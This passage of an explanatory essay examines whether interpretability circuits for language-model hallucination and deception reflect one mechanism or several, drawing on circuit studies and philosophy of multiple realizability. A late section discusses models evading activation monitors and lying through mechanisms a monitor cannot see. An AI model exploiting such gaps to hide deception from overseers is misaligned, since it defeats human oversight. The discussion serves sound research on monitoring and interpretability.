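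The circuits looked more specialized than they were, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call *phantom specialization*. In all but the smallest model, circuits for rare words were larger than circuits for common ones, and circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. The researchers then took the connections found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on words from the same band and by 0.733 on words from the others. Connections that seemed specific to rare words therefore helped almost as much with common words.

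A core of connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest. The stricter core, found in all five conditions, recovered between 14% and 71%, and did worst in the largest model. This makes sense if a model has several routes for the same information and small differences in the data determine which route survives pruning. Each extraction then contains enough routes to do the task, but few routes appear every time. Repeated extractions from the same band fit this explanation. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three extractions, yet circuits performed about equally well on data from the other extractions.

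Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of testing circuits can hide such differences. When testing a circuit, many researchers keep every outgoing connection of each component, including connections that the algorithm removed. Tested this way, the strict core gained between 0.22 and 0.85 in accuracy, so a very incomplete circuit could look nearly complete.

The study gives strong evidence that different connections don't imply different mechanisms. It gives weaker evidence that the model has only one mechanism for copying, for three reasons:

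- Transfer was uneven. In the largest model, circuits for rare words got 92% right on common words, but circuits for common words got only 72% right on rare ones.
- The researchers copied activations between bands, and in all but the smallest model the answer followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time. But these figures come from layers near the end of each model, where the answer may already be complete. Two different mechanisms would pass this test if they wrote their answers in the same format.
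- They tried to build a comparison task that needed a different mechanism, copying in reverse, but the model got 0% right. The study therefore doesn't show that its tests would detect a second mechanism.

### Circuits that change with the method

Two months later, *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reported a much less reassuring result from varying the method of analysis. Mahale studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". He combined options from published work for seven kinds of analytic choice, including how to score connections, what to replace removed connections with, and how to measure success. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

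A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, such as "early layers, distributed". Two circuits picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41%) attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common (28%) to late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their connections.

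Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, 27% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. Random circuits of equal size disagreed 38% of the time, so the extraction methods find something real, but a different method often doesn't find the same thing.

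Mahale also asked whether the circuits succeed and fail on the same examples. Two circuits agreed on 60% of examples, in the sense that both were right or both were wrong. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here κ was 0.015, so chance alone would produce nearly all of the 60%. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable and presents this as a reply to Bayat Makou and colleagues.

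#### Why the two results can both be right

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and varied the words, and nearly all their circuits reproduced most of the model's accuracy. Mahale kept the model and the task fixed and varied the method, and the circuits' accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 0.95 depending on their size. Picking one of the two names at random would give 0.5. A third of the circuits had just 10 of the model's 32,491 connections. If two circuits can barely do the task, a difference between them shows that the extraction failed, not that the model has two mechanisms.

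Bayat Makou and colleagues report 83–93% agreement on individual examples in the four larger models, but this is also less different from 60% than it seems. Two circuits that are each right 92% of the time, with unrelated errors, would agree on 0.92² + 0.08², or about 85%, of examples. Mahale's raw agreement also reached 92% at the best circuit size, with κ still below 0.05. When agreement is that high, κ is hard to interpret because it depends on a few errors that may be close calls. The case for a single copying mechanism therefore has to rest on the transfer results.

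Mahale's reply shows that extracted circuits are often not interchangeable, but it does not establish how many mechanisms the model has. So a single extraction is poor evidence for any particular mechanism, much as one unstable list of H-neurons is poor evidence about where false answers come from.

### Testing whether a network follows an algorithm

Researchers can also ask whether two circuits follow the same algorithm. The formal tool for this is *causal abstraction*, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, develop as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. It requires a map τ, which translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map ω, which translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

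τ(network after *i*) = algorithm after ω(*i*).

Intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same state as translating the intervention and then applying it to the algorithm.

The usual experiment is an *interchange intervention*, which is activation patching with a prediction from the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with pairs of shapes and the rule of the comparing circuit, which answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does:

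1. Run the network on a base input: pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false".
2. Run it on a source input: square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. Here only the second pair matches.
3. Repeat the base run, but copy in the source run's activations for the neurons that supposedly represent whether the second pair matches.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction. Both pairs now count as matching, so the network should answer "true".

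*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. High accuracy for the same algorithm on two circuits is evidence that both implement it. If the network also gives the predicted answers when the base comes from one condition and the source from another, the circuits' states are interchangeable too.

When a concept is spread over many neurons, researchers rotate the activations into new coordinates, swap some of them, and rotate back, as *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes. They train the rotation to make the network's output match the algorithm's prediction, so a close match could partly reflect the training.

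This problem gets worse with more flexible maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, some map will fit one to the other. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, which lets a sufficiently flexible map identify the input from the activations and compute the algorithm's state itself, without the network having computed it. With such maps, language models with random weights scored 100% on the John-and-Mary task, even though they cannot do the task themselves.

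Allowing only linear maps, such as rotations, avoids this result but requires assuming that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks sometimes don't. A high score is therefore convincing only if the researchers chose the type of map in advance and the same procedure fails on random networks.

Other limits remain even with simple maps. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that interchange intervention accuracy checks only the output, not the algorithm's other variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where the network represents each variable. In the XOR network, two different algorithms got perfect scores, so a successful swap may fit several algorithms equally well. A failed swap still counts against a proposed algorithm, at least under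 the chosen map.

### Comparing different models

The criteria of same components and same connections don't work for comparing circuits in different models. Trott (2025) explains in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that the numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary. The third head in one model has no special relation to the third head in another, even if both models learned from the same data. The H-neurons that Gao and colleagues found in six models can't be the same neurons, so anything the models share must be in what those neurons do or how they developed.

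Trott proposes five respects in which circuits in different models can correspond:

- Function: they do the same job.
- Development: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Position: they are at a similar depth.
- Relations: they interact with other components in similar ways.
- Configuration: they occupy similar regions in the space of possible weights or activations.

Trott considers only function strictly necessary, and uses the others to strengthen the case.

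Trott studied attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in four sizes of Pythia model. Each size had nine versions that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices made in training. Such heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps in all four sizes, but their location varied. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. These would count as two mechanisms if one mechanism must always be in the same position, but as one if it only has to develop in the same way. Trott measured only which tokens the heads attend to, not how they affect the output, so the study doesn't establish that they have the same function.

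Sun and Toneva compared whole circuits across models. On the John-and-Mary task, congruity averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This matches earlier work that found different circuits in the two families. If the result holds up, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply what they learn to a larger one. However, the test creates model variants by altering components outside a known circuit. If that circuit is wrong, the variants may not share the original model's algorithm, and Mahale's results show that circuits for this task can be unstable in GPT-2 small.

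### A procedure for two findings about false answers

The following procedure combines these lessons. The advice on repeated extraction and transfer comes from Bayat Makou and colleagues, and Mahale recommends reporting the results for a claim under all defensible methods.

1. **Extract repeatedly.** Extract each circuit at least three times from fresh samples of questions, using more than one method. Discard circuits that reproduce the behaviour poorly.
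2. **Compare overlap with noise.** Check whether the two findings differ more from each other than repeated extractions of the same finding do.
3. **Test function.** Run each circuit on the other's questions, keeping only the selected connections. Correct agreement on individual examples for chance.
4. **Swap states.** Copy intermediate states between conditions, in layers where the model has not yet settled on an answer. Repeat the analysis on networks with random weights.
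5. **Include a known difference.** Run the same tests on two circuits that are known to work differently, to make sure that the tests can detect two mechanisms.
6. **Report everything that fits.** List all the explanations that pass, and the share of methods that support each one.

Suppose one team finds a circuit behind a model's false answers about obscure athletes, and another finds one behind the same model's false answers about obscure medicines. Both teams think the model answers when a name seems familiar enough and otherwise declines. The circuits share only 18% of their connections, so the teams announce two mechanisms. Here are two invented sets of results they might get from the procedure.

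| Measurement | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Connections shared by repeated extractions on one topic | 22% | 22% |
| Connections shared between topics | 18% | 18% |
| False answers a circuit reproduces on its own topic | 90% | 90% |
| False answers it reproduces on the other topic | 86% | 30% |
| Refusals that become answers when familiarity is copied within a topic | 80% | 80% |
| Refusals that become answers when familiarity is copied between topics | 76% | 8% |

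The overlap is the same in both cases and barely lower than the overlap between repeated extractions, so it gives the teams no reason to claim two mechanisms. In case 1, the circuits transfer and the states are interchangeable, which supports a single mechanism. In case 2, neither is true, so two mechanisms are more likely.

The circuits could also transfer, as in case 1, while the swaps fail, as in case 2. The model might then follow the same steps for both topics but represent the familiarity of athletes and of medicines in different directions. This counts as one mechanism if the algorithm has to be the same, but as two if the states have to be interchangeable. An engineer who plans to steer the model should count two, because a direction that makes it decline questions about athletes would probably have little effect on questions about medicines.

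Even in case 1, the teams may not know which algorithm they have found. The model might add up the familiarity of all the names in a question, or it might use only the most familiar name. If each question contains only one name, both algorithms predict the same result for every swap. Their predictions could differ for a question that mentions a slightly familiar athlete and a slightly familiar medicine, because the sum could exceed the model's threshold even if neither name would alone. Until someone tests such questions, the teams should report both algorithms.

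## Whether one kind of falsehood can have several mechanisms

Suppose researchers show that a model's false answers about athletes and its false answers about medicines have different mechanisms. They could still treat the answers as one kind of falsehood that arises in two ways, or they could conclude that the answers are two different kinds. Philosophers have argued about this choice since the 1960s under the name *multiple realizability*, mostly with pain as the example.

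### Pain in humans and octopuses

In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam attacked the theory that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state, as water is identical to H₂O. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* reconstructs the argument in three steps:

1. Some mental kinds, such as pain, can have physically different realizers. A realizer is the physical state that makes up the mental state in a particular creature.
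2. A mental kind that can have different realizers is not identical to any one of them.
3. So some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

Putnam supported the first step by noting that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, although their brains differ greatly. A defender of the identity theory would have to name a single physical state that every creature in pain has and that no creature could have without being in pain.

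Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974 to the "special sciences", such as psychology and economics. Shells, coins and cheques can all be money. Fodor accepted that every payment is a physical event, but denied that payments form a physical *kind*. A physical description of everything that could count as money would be too varied to appear in a law of physics, yet economists can state useful generalizations about money. On this view, a kind can be real and explain things even if its instances have nothing physical in common.

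The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn gave an example of what a purely physical description would miss. An American pedestrian sees a car crash, runs to a phone and dials 9 and then 1. We can be almost certain that the next digit will be 1, because we know what the pedestrian saw, knows and intends. A description of this pedestrian's neurons and muscles would cover only one of the countless ways to learn the emergency number and dial it. Similarly, the claim that models rewarded for guessing tend to answer when unsure could be true of many models whose circuits have little in common.

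The philosopher David Lewis replied to Putnam with a comparison to a lottery. "There is only one winning number", "the winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" contradict each other, but they are consistent if each week has one winning number, which was 03 this week and 61 last week. Pain might likewise be realized by one physical state in each type of nervous system. Temperature already works like this. In a gas it is the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but a vacuum can have a temperature without containing any molecules. Physicists still regard the reduction of temperature as a textbook success.

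Lewis's reply suggests that a claim about mechanisms should specify which models it covers. Terence Horgan raised the possibility that a mental state has different realizers even within one person at one moment. Similarly, a language model uses the same parameters for questions of every sort, so it could easily have several routes to a false answer. If it does, the claim must also specify which questions it covers.

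### Jade and the limits of a sample

Jaegwon Kim's *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992) accepts for the sake of argument that mental states have many realizers, but concludes that this makes them unsuitable as scientific kinds.

Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures, though people once thought it was one. Suppose millions of green samples seem to support the law "jade is green", but geologists check the records and find that every sample was jadeite. The samples are then evidence that jadeite is green, but not that nephrite is. Philosophers call a generalization *projectible* if each case that fits it is a reason to expect the next one to fit, so "jade is green" is not projectible.

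A mixed category can make evidence about one thing seem to support a claim about another. Suppose we observe a thousand black ravens, each of which is also a black member of the category "raven or swan". If the ravens confirmed that everything in that category is black, they would also confirm that swans are black. Any category can be divided in words, but Jaegwon Kim argues that this doesn't make every category mixed. African and non-African emeralds, for example, are alike in the relevant ways, so he counts them as one kind.

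He then generalizes the point to pain:

1. *Realization.* A creature is in pain exactly when the right physical conditions are present, and generalizations about pain hold because of the way those physical conditions work.
2. *Causal inheritance.* Each instance of pain has the same causal powers as its physical realizer.
3. *Classification by causal powers.* Things belong to one scientific kind to the extent that they have similar causal powers.
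4. *Diversity.* The realizers of pain in different species have different causal powers.
5. So pain is not a single scientific kind.

Jaegwon Kim argues that if psychologists confirm in humans that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety, they have no reason to expect the same of Martians with differently wired brains. On his view, psychology becomes a set of local theories rather than a pseudoscience, and biologists could in principle explain each theory for one type of creature. "Pain" remains a useful concept, like "jade", which refers to two different minerals.

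The fourth step is the weakest, because causal powers can differ in some respects and not in others. Steel corkscrews rust and plastic ones don't, but both pull corks. A finding about one realizer can carry over to another if it depends only on powers they share. The argument is therefore strongest against generalizations that depend on how a realizer works inside. For example, a repair that silences a component can't be expected to work on a mechanism that lacks that component.

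Testing a random sample of jade would help because it would include both of the minerals called jade, but the result would hold only for jade with the same mix of the two. Similarly, suppose a detector catches 90% of the false statements that mechanism A produces and 30% of those that mechanism B produces. If A produces 80% of the false statements in the test, the detector catches 78% overall. If users then ask different questions and A produces only 20%, the detector catches 42%, although neither it nor the model has changed.

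### Which differences matter

Some philosophers doubt that multiple realization is common. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, Bechtel and Mundale (1997) argue that it looks common because people compare minds in less detail than brains. Someone who says that humans and octopuses both feel hunger is ignoring differences in what they eat and how they look for it. A more detailed comparison would show differences in their hunger as well as in their brains. When neuroscientists compare brains in as little detail, they also match areas across species. Korbinian Brodmann, who published a famous map of the brain in the early twentieth century, compared 55 species and gave corresponding areas the same numbers.

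The same mismatch can occur in research on language models. A researcher who treats all confident errors as one phenomenon, but compares circuits connection by connection, will nearly always find several circuits for it. The copying circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues shared few connections but performed much the same function.

Bechtel and Mundale's diagnosis is persuasive, but it could make their position impossible to refute. Whenever two brain states seem to realize the same mental state, Bechtel and Mundale can say that a closer look would reveal two mental states. We need an independent standard for which differences count.

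The philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro propose one in the Blog of the APA's *On Multiple Realization* (2017). On their account, two types of thing are different realizers of a kind if they meet four conditions:

- Some classification puts them in the same kind.
- Another classification puts them in different kinds.
- The features that separate them in the second classification are among those that unite them in the first.
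- The difference is more than ordinary variation within the kind.

Digital and analogue watches meet all four conditions, because they keep time in different ways, and keeping time is what makes both of them watches. Two analogue watches whose minute hands differ slightly in length don't qualify. Nor do a watch and an hourglass, because an hourglass isn't enough like a watch.

One model may guess because its threshold for doubt has risen, and another because a new component lowers its doubt. These models are also different realizers, because they differ in the features that make them answer. Two models that decline to answer at doubt levels of 0.88 and 0.90 are more like the watches with different minute hands.

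By this standard, many supposed examples look doubtful. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, discusses ferrets whose optic nerves researchers had redirected to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets could apparently see with it. Critics replied that these ferrets saw much worse than normal ones, so the abilities were less alike than they seemed. They added that the realizers were also less different than they seemed, because the rewired area had developed some of the anatomy of a visual area. Polger still thinks memory probably has several realizers, since humans rely on the hippocampus and bees on structures called mushroom bodies.

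Kenneth Aizawa and Carl Gillett argue that multiple realization is common, with colour vision as one example. The light-sensitive proteins in the eye vary slightly from person to person, but vision scientists do not divide normal colour vision into a separate kind for each variant. Aizawa and Gillett conclude that neuroscience alone doesn't settle whether to split a psychological kind, because the answer also depends on what psychologists need the kind for. Aizawa's *Neuroscience and multiple realization* (2009) also challenges the argument from brain maps. Much of this disagreement is about how big a difference has to be before it counts. For false statements, a practical standard is whether the difference changes which detectors and repairs work.

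### Causes that cover most cases

An explanation can name what the different realizers share or describe each one. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that adding detail never makes an explanation worse. If different cigarettes contain different carcinogens, for example, naming the carcinogen explains a patient's lung cancer at least as well as naming smoking.

Ross (2020), in *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective*, replies that this is true of one patient but not of lung cancer in a population. Removing one carcinogen would prevent only some cases, whereas stopping people from smoking would prevent most. Smoking therefore has a wider *scope of control*, which Ross regards as an objective advantage. Similarly, a circuit may fully explain one false answer but only a small share of a model's false answers.

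Listing all the causes doesn't solve the problem. Somewhere between 75 and 300 gene mutations can cause retinitis pigmentosa, an eye disease, and a list of them doesn't explain why they all lead to the same disease. Unlike the carcinogens, the mutations don't seem to share a higher-level cause. But they all lead to the death of light-sensitive cells in the retina, which biologists call a *final common pathway*.

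Two different mechanisms may still have something in common. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a familiar name can suppress the "can't answer" features. If an insistent user suppressed the same features by another route, the two mechanisms would share a final step, and strengthening those features might prevent both kinds of false answer.

Scope can't be the only standard, though. A cause as broad as choosing tokens covers every false statement a model makes, but it also covers every true one. Ross also requires a cause to be proportional to its effect, which excludes causes that do not distinguish false statements from true ones.

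### Splitting a category or keeping it

Scientists often adjust their categories to fit the mechanisms they find. Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, give examples from psychiatry. Psychiatrists should split schizophrenia into two disorders if it turned out to have two kinds of mechanism, and lump major and minor depression into one if they turned out to have the same kind. The new categories should then be better for prediction and treatment.

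Craver, in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, published in 2009, argues that this procedure can't free a classification from human conventions. Onishi and Serpico describe three decisions that mechanisms alone don't settle:

- *Where the mechanism ends.* Someone has to decide which of the many factors that influence a process are parts of it.
- *How abstractly to describe it.* Two mechanisms can be the same in outline but differ in detail.
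- *Which stage to classify by.* Different causes can lead to the same process in the body, and one cause can lead to different processes. Syphilis, for example, can produce different clusters of symptoms in its late stage.

The choice of stage depends on whether the aim is to prevent a disease or treat it. Similarly, a developer who designs training would group false statements by what training rewarded, while an engineer who repairs a finished model would group them by which components to change. Neither grouping is arbitrary, because which one serves a given purpose is a matter of fact.

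Splitting can also go too far. Craver (2004), in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, begins with a case where it worked. Surgeons removed the hippocampus from both sides of the brain of a patient known as H.M. to treat his severe epilepsy. Afterward, he could still learn new skills but could no longer retain new facts or events. This helped convince researchers that memory for facts and memory for skills are separate kinds.

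The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran used similar reasoning to argue that the self is an illusion. A patient known as DF could not recognize an object's shape but could reach for the object accurately, so separate systems in the brain must handle the two tasks. But a mouse contains many separable mechanisms and is still one kind of animal. Craver also points out that our two kidneys can fail independently, and nobody concludes that there are two kinds of blood filtering. He thinks separate mechanisms justify dividing a kind in two only if they also differ in context or history, such as in what triggers them, what they do for the organism or how they developed.

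Two circuits that respond to the same questions and produce the same false answers are therefore two instances of one kind, like a person's two kidneys, unless they arose differently. A lie and a failure to recall a fact are more plausibly separate kinds, because only the lie responds to a reason to mislead.

### Diseases defined by their causes

Medicine has a precedent for defining a category by its mechanism. The historian K. Codell Carter traces how nineteenth-century doctors moved from classifying diseases by symptoms to classifying them by causes. In 1882 Robert Koch identified the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. Doctors had given separate names to a wasting disease of the lungs and a swelling of the glands in the neck, but found the same bacterium in both. They now classified wasting of the lungs without that infection as a different disease.

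The philosopher Alex Broadbent calls this approach the *monocausal model*. It requires a disease to have a cause that contributes to every case and is enough to produce the disease in suitable circumstances. Lung cancer doesn't fit, since some people who get it have never smoked and many smokers never get it. In *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, de Canson defends a related view, on which a disease's mechanism is what ties together its symptoms, biological signs, response to treatment and likely course.

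Once doctors define tuberculosis by its bacterium, it is true by definition that this bacterium causes all tuberculosis. Koch still made a discovery, because doctors had already identified the patients by other means, and he found that so many of them had the bacterium.

A claim about false statements can become true by definition in the same way. If researchers find a mechanism behind some of a model's false statements, call only those hallucinations, and dismiss the rest as ordinary mistakes, the mechanism accounts for every hallucination without a new experiment. For instance, the failures that Yeom and colleagues analysed were a minority of each model's errors. Anyone who counted only these as hallucinations could claim that all hallucinations are commitment failures, and no measurement could disprove it.

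Redefining a term can still be worthwhile if the new category leads to better predictions or repairs. But researchers should report what share of the original category the mechanism accounts for, so that readers don't mistake the redefinition for a discovery.

### "Hallucination" and "deception" as categories

The definition of a hallucination doesn't mention a mechanism, and part of it only rules out an aim to mislead. Gardeners define weeds similarly, as plants nobody wants in a given place, and there is no reason to expect all weeds to have the same biology.

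Whether a statement is false depends on the world as well as on the model. Suppose a model names a country's president the day before a new president takes office, and gives the same answer to the same question a day later. Every activation could be identical, but only the second answer is false. So no mechanism inside the model could produce all its false statements and none of its true ones. At best, a mechanism could produce statements when they are likely to be false, for example when the model has no stored answer.

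Deception, like a watch, is defined by what it does, so we should expect that several mechanisms can produce it, just as several mechanisms can keep time.

Some claims about lies are also true by definition. If researchers count a statement as a lie only when the model represents the truth, then every lie must involve such a representation. They would still need to find out how the model gets from that representation to a false statement, and whether it does so in the same way when it lies to sell a car as when it lies to hide a mistake. Defining deception by a particular component would be riskier. If developers call a model deceptive only when certain "deception features" are active, a model that misleads people without using those features will count as honest.

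### Testing whether detectors and repairs carry over

Jaegwon Kim's jade argument suggests a practical test for a category of falsehoods. Researchers develop a detector and a repair on some of the falsehoods in the category, then try both on the rest. If both work about as well on the rest, the category supports the predictions people want to make with it, whatever its philosophical status.

Here are invented results for a detector and a repair that researchers developed on questions about facts the model never learned. A detector score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column gives the share of false statements that the repair turns into true statements or refusals.

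| False statements tested | Detector score | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Facts never learned, new questions | 0.88 | 70% |
| Facts never learned, new prompt format | 0.81 | 58% |
| False premises accepted | 0.80 | 55% |
| Facts known but not retrieved | 0.82 | 9% |
| Lies | 0.55 | 4% |

Testing with the new prompt format measures how much performance drops when the kind of false statement stays the same. This comparison is necessary because Aghzal and colleagues found that a change of format alone can weaken a repair. False premises cause hardly any further drop, so the researchers have no reason to treat them separately. With facts the model has learned but fails to retrieve, the detector works but the repair doesn't. These errors probably share a sign, such as uncertainty, with errors about facts the model never learned, but not the step that the repair changes.

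Both tools fail on lies. Before the researchers conclude that lies have another mechanism, they should check whether a detector trained on lies works in the same layers. If it does, those layers contain the information in a different form. The researchers should also test whether tools developed on lies work on errors about facts the model never learned, and confirm that any repair leaves true statements unchanged.

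Successful transfer doesn't prove that the whole mechanism is the same. A thermometer detects fever, and paracetamol often lowers it, whether the patient has influenza or malaria, because both infections raise the body's temperature through a shared step in the brain. But paracetamol cures neither disease, and the treatments for them differ. Whether fever counts as one kind of thing or several therefore depends on whether the goal is to lower the patient's temperature or to cure the disease.

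### What several mechanisms mean for AI safety

Some researchers in AI safety argue that multiple realizability limits what anyone can achieve by studying a model's mechanisms:

1. To predict or prevent harmful behaviour from inside a model, people have to identify the internal states that it depends on.
2. A model can produce the same behaviour through many different internal states. After researchers ablate one part, other parts often compensate. In some experiments, models have also kept producing harmful output while their activations looked harmless to a monitor.
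3. More capable models will probably have more such alternatives.
4. So knowledge of particular mechanisms will not reliably predict or prevent harmful behaviour.

The second step is weaker than it looks. Compensation is usually partial, and some of it comes from rescaling rather than a second mechanism. Evading a monitor shows only that the behaviour didn't need whatever the monitor was measuring. By Polger and Shapiro's third condition, a difference counts as a different realizer only if it plays a part in producing the behaviour. The model may therefore have a single mechanism, and the monitor may have been measuring something that merely accompanied it. A monitor that measures a step the behaviour requires should be harder to evade.

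The conclusion also requires a mechanism that all models share, but a local explanation of the model they are about to release would be enough for developers. If that model's harmful behaviours have a final common pathway, developers may not even need to know every route that leads to it. The third step is a reasonable guess about future models, but the evidence for the second step doesn't establish it.

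However, the argument is right that a monitor's silence is weaker evidence than an alarm. Jaegwon Kim observes that a designer who wants to control when a state does and doesn't occur needs a physical condition that is necessary as well as sufficient for it in that system. A monitor for one mechanism tracks a condition that may be sufficient for a lie but not necessary, so the model could lie without triggering the alarm.

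Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 statements are lies, and a monitor catches 90% of the lies that come from mechanism A, with no false alarms. If A produces all the lies, 10 of the 910 statements that pass are lies, or 1.1%. If half the lies come from another mechanism that the monitor can't detect, 55 of the 955 that pass are lies, or 5.8%. Developers who test the monitor only on lies from mechanism A will measure the same 90% in both cases, so they can't tell from the test which figure applies.

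## Judging the claim that hallucination has a single mechanism

Several research groups have proposed a single mechanism for hallucination, but they don't agree on what it is. One group proposes that instruction tuning sharpens a model's choice of words. Other proposals involve features that respond to familiar names, or a gradual drift towards the wrong meaning as a question passes through the layers. Researchers who sorted false answers by what happens inside the model found at least two kinds.

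### The claim about instruction tuning

Yeom and colleagues make the most explicit recent claim of a "single mechanism." They argue that instruction tuning makes larger models commit to an answer more sharply, whether the answer is right or wrong.

Their central measure is the probability a model gives to the right answer under all its names together. They list every token that could begin an accepted name, and add up the probabilities of those tokens at the moment the model starts to answer:

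P_mass = sum of P(*v*) over every listed first token *v*.

For Saint Basil's Cathedral, P_mass was 0.501, mostly from "Saint" (0.244), "C" (0.131) and "St" (0.115), but the most likely single token was "Mos", at 0.312. The P_mass figure is generous because "C" could begin many other names, but without "C" the right answer still has 0.370, more than "Mos".

Yeom and colleagues call an error a *commitment failure* if P_mass was at least 0.2. They tested nine instruction-tuned models on 3,000 short factual questions each, and 16–47% of the errors met this threshold. The table divides the errors of the smallest and largest tuned models in each family.

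| Model | Errors | P_mass at least 0.2, wrong first token | P_mass at least 0.2, right first token but wrong continuation | P_mass below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.8B | 2,751 | 2.9% | 13.5% | 83.5% |
| Qwen, 72B | 1,908 | 6.0% | 34.7% | 59.3% |
| Llama, 1B | 2,559 | 3.3% | 12.4% | 84.3% |
| Llama, 70B | 1,659 | 10.2% | 36.8% | 53.0% |

The errors in the last column need another explanation, because the model gave the right answer little probability. It may never have learned the fact, or may have failed to recall it. Some of these errors may be refusals, which the grading rule counts as wrong. Many errors still need another explanation under a looser threshold. Commitment failures make up 27–54% of the errors at a threshold of 0.1 and 7–37% at 0.4.

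Errors in which the first token is correct are hard to interpret. If the answer is Adam Smith and the model says "Adam Levine", all the probability on "Adam" counts towards Adam Smith, even if the model favoured Levine from the start. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish whether the model initially favoured Smith or Levine.

They also describe errors in which the first two tokens match an accepted name, such as "George Washington Carver" when the answer is George Washington. But their substring matching should have counted this response as correct, because it contains "George Washington", so it is unclear what these errors are. They make up more than three quarters of the wrong continuations in the two largest tuned models, and some could be right answers in a form missing from the list of accepted names. Reading a hundred of them would probably show what they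 are.

The clearest cases are errors in which the first token is wrong, such as "Mos". They make up between 2.9% and 10.2% of the errors in the nine tuned models.

### Whether sharper choices cause the errors

Yeom and colleagues ran the models and recorded probabilities and activations, but did not silence, steer or patch any component. They also trained no models, so they could not compare two copies of a model that differ only in how sharply they commit. Their evidence about instruction tuning comes from comparing published base models with their tuned versions, which differ in many other ways.

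In an appendix, Yeom and colleagues distinguish "two structurally different mechanisms" of commitment failure. In the first, the right answer's probability is split among several spellings, as with Saint Basil's. In the second, nearly all of it is on one spelling, but a wrong token is more probable still. The first mechanism explains few errors in large tuned models. When they changed the decoding rule to group tokens with the same meaning, they rescued 2.4% of the wrong-first-token errors in the tuned 70B Llama (about four of 170) and 1.8% in the tuned 72B Qwen (about two of 114). In the base versions, they rescued 5.7% and 6.7%.

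Sharpening could still connect the two patterns. A simple way to sharpen probabilities is to square each one and rescale them to add up to 1. In the Saint Basil's example, the squares are 0.097 for "Mos" and 0.060, 0.017 and 0.013 for the three spellings of the right answer, which add up to 0.090. The right answer had more total probability than "Mos" before sharpening and has slightly less afterwards. Sharpening has turned a split answer into one that grouping can't recover, which supports the idea that one process produces both patterns.

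But "Mos" is the most probable token both before and after. This kind of sharpening never changes which token is most probable, so it can't turn a right answer into a wrong one under greedy decoding, which Yeom and colleagues used throughout. It explains why a model is confident in a wrong answer, but any new errors would have to come from changes in the order of the tokens, which real instruction tuning also causes.

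Results from the base models also suggest that tuning doesn't produce most commitment failures, since the base models should have far fewer if it did. These failures made up 42% of the errors in the base version of the 72B Qwen and 41% in the tuned version. In the 70B Llama the figures were 40% and 47%, and in the 3B Llama 27% and 28%. Most of the smaller Qwen base models had very low rates, but they tend to begin with blank lines, so their first token isn't where they choose an answer.

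Yeom and colleagues also compared wrong-first-token errors with correct answers in a tuned 9B Qwen, using only questions where P_mass was at least 0.2. The probability of the right answer's most probable spelling averaged 0.26 in the errors and 0.78 in the correct answers. They describe the two groups as matched, although average P_mass was about 0.26 in the errors and 0.79 in the correct answers. So the comparison mostly shows that the model tends to be right when it gives the right answer more probability. Part of the gap is guaranteed, because a right token must have less than half the probability when a wrong token is more probable.

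The evidence on longer answers is inconsistent. For full-sentence answers from the same model, P_mass in wrong answers averaged 0.77 at the moment of choice according to the main text, but stayed near zero at every step according to an appendix.

### Familiar names and the default refusal

Another account begins with why a model answers at all. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for familiar names in Claude 3.5 Haiku suppress a default refusal. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found related features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024).

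They asked models for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the names in between. They then broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For each direction, they subtracted the share of unknown names that activated it from the share of known names that did.

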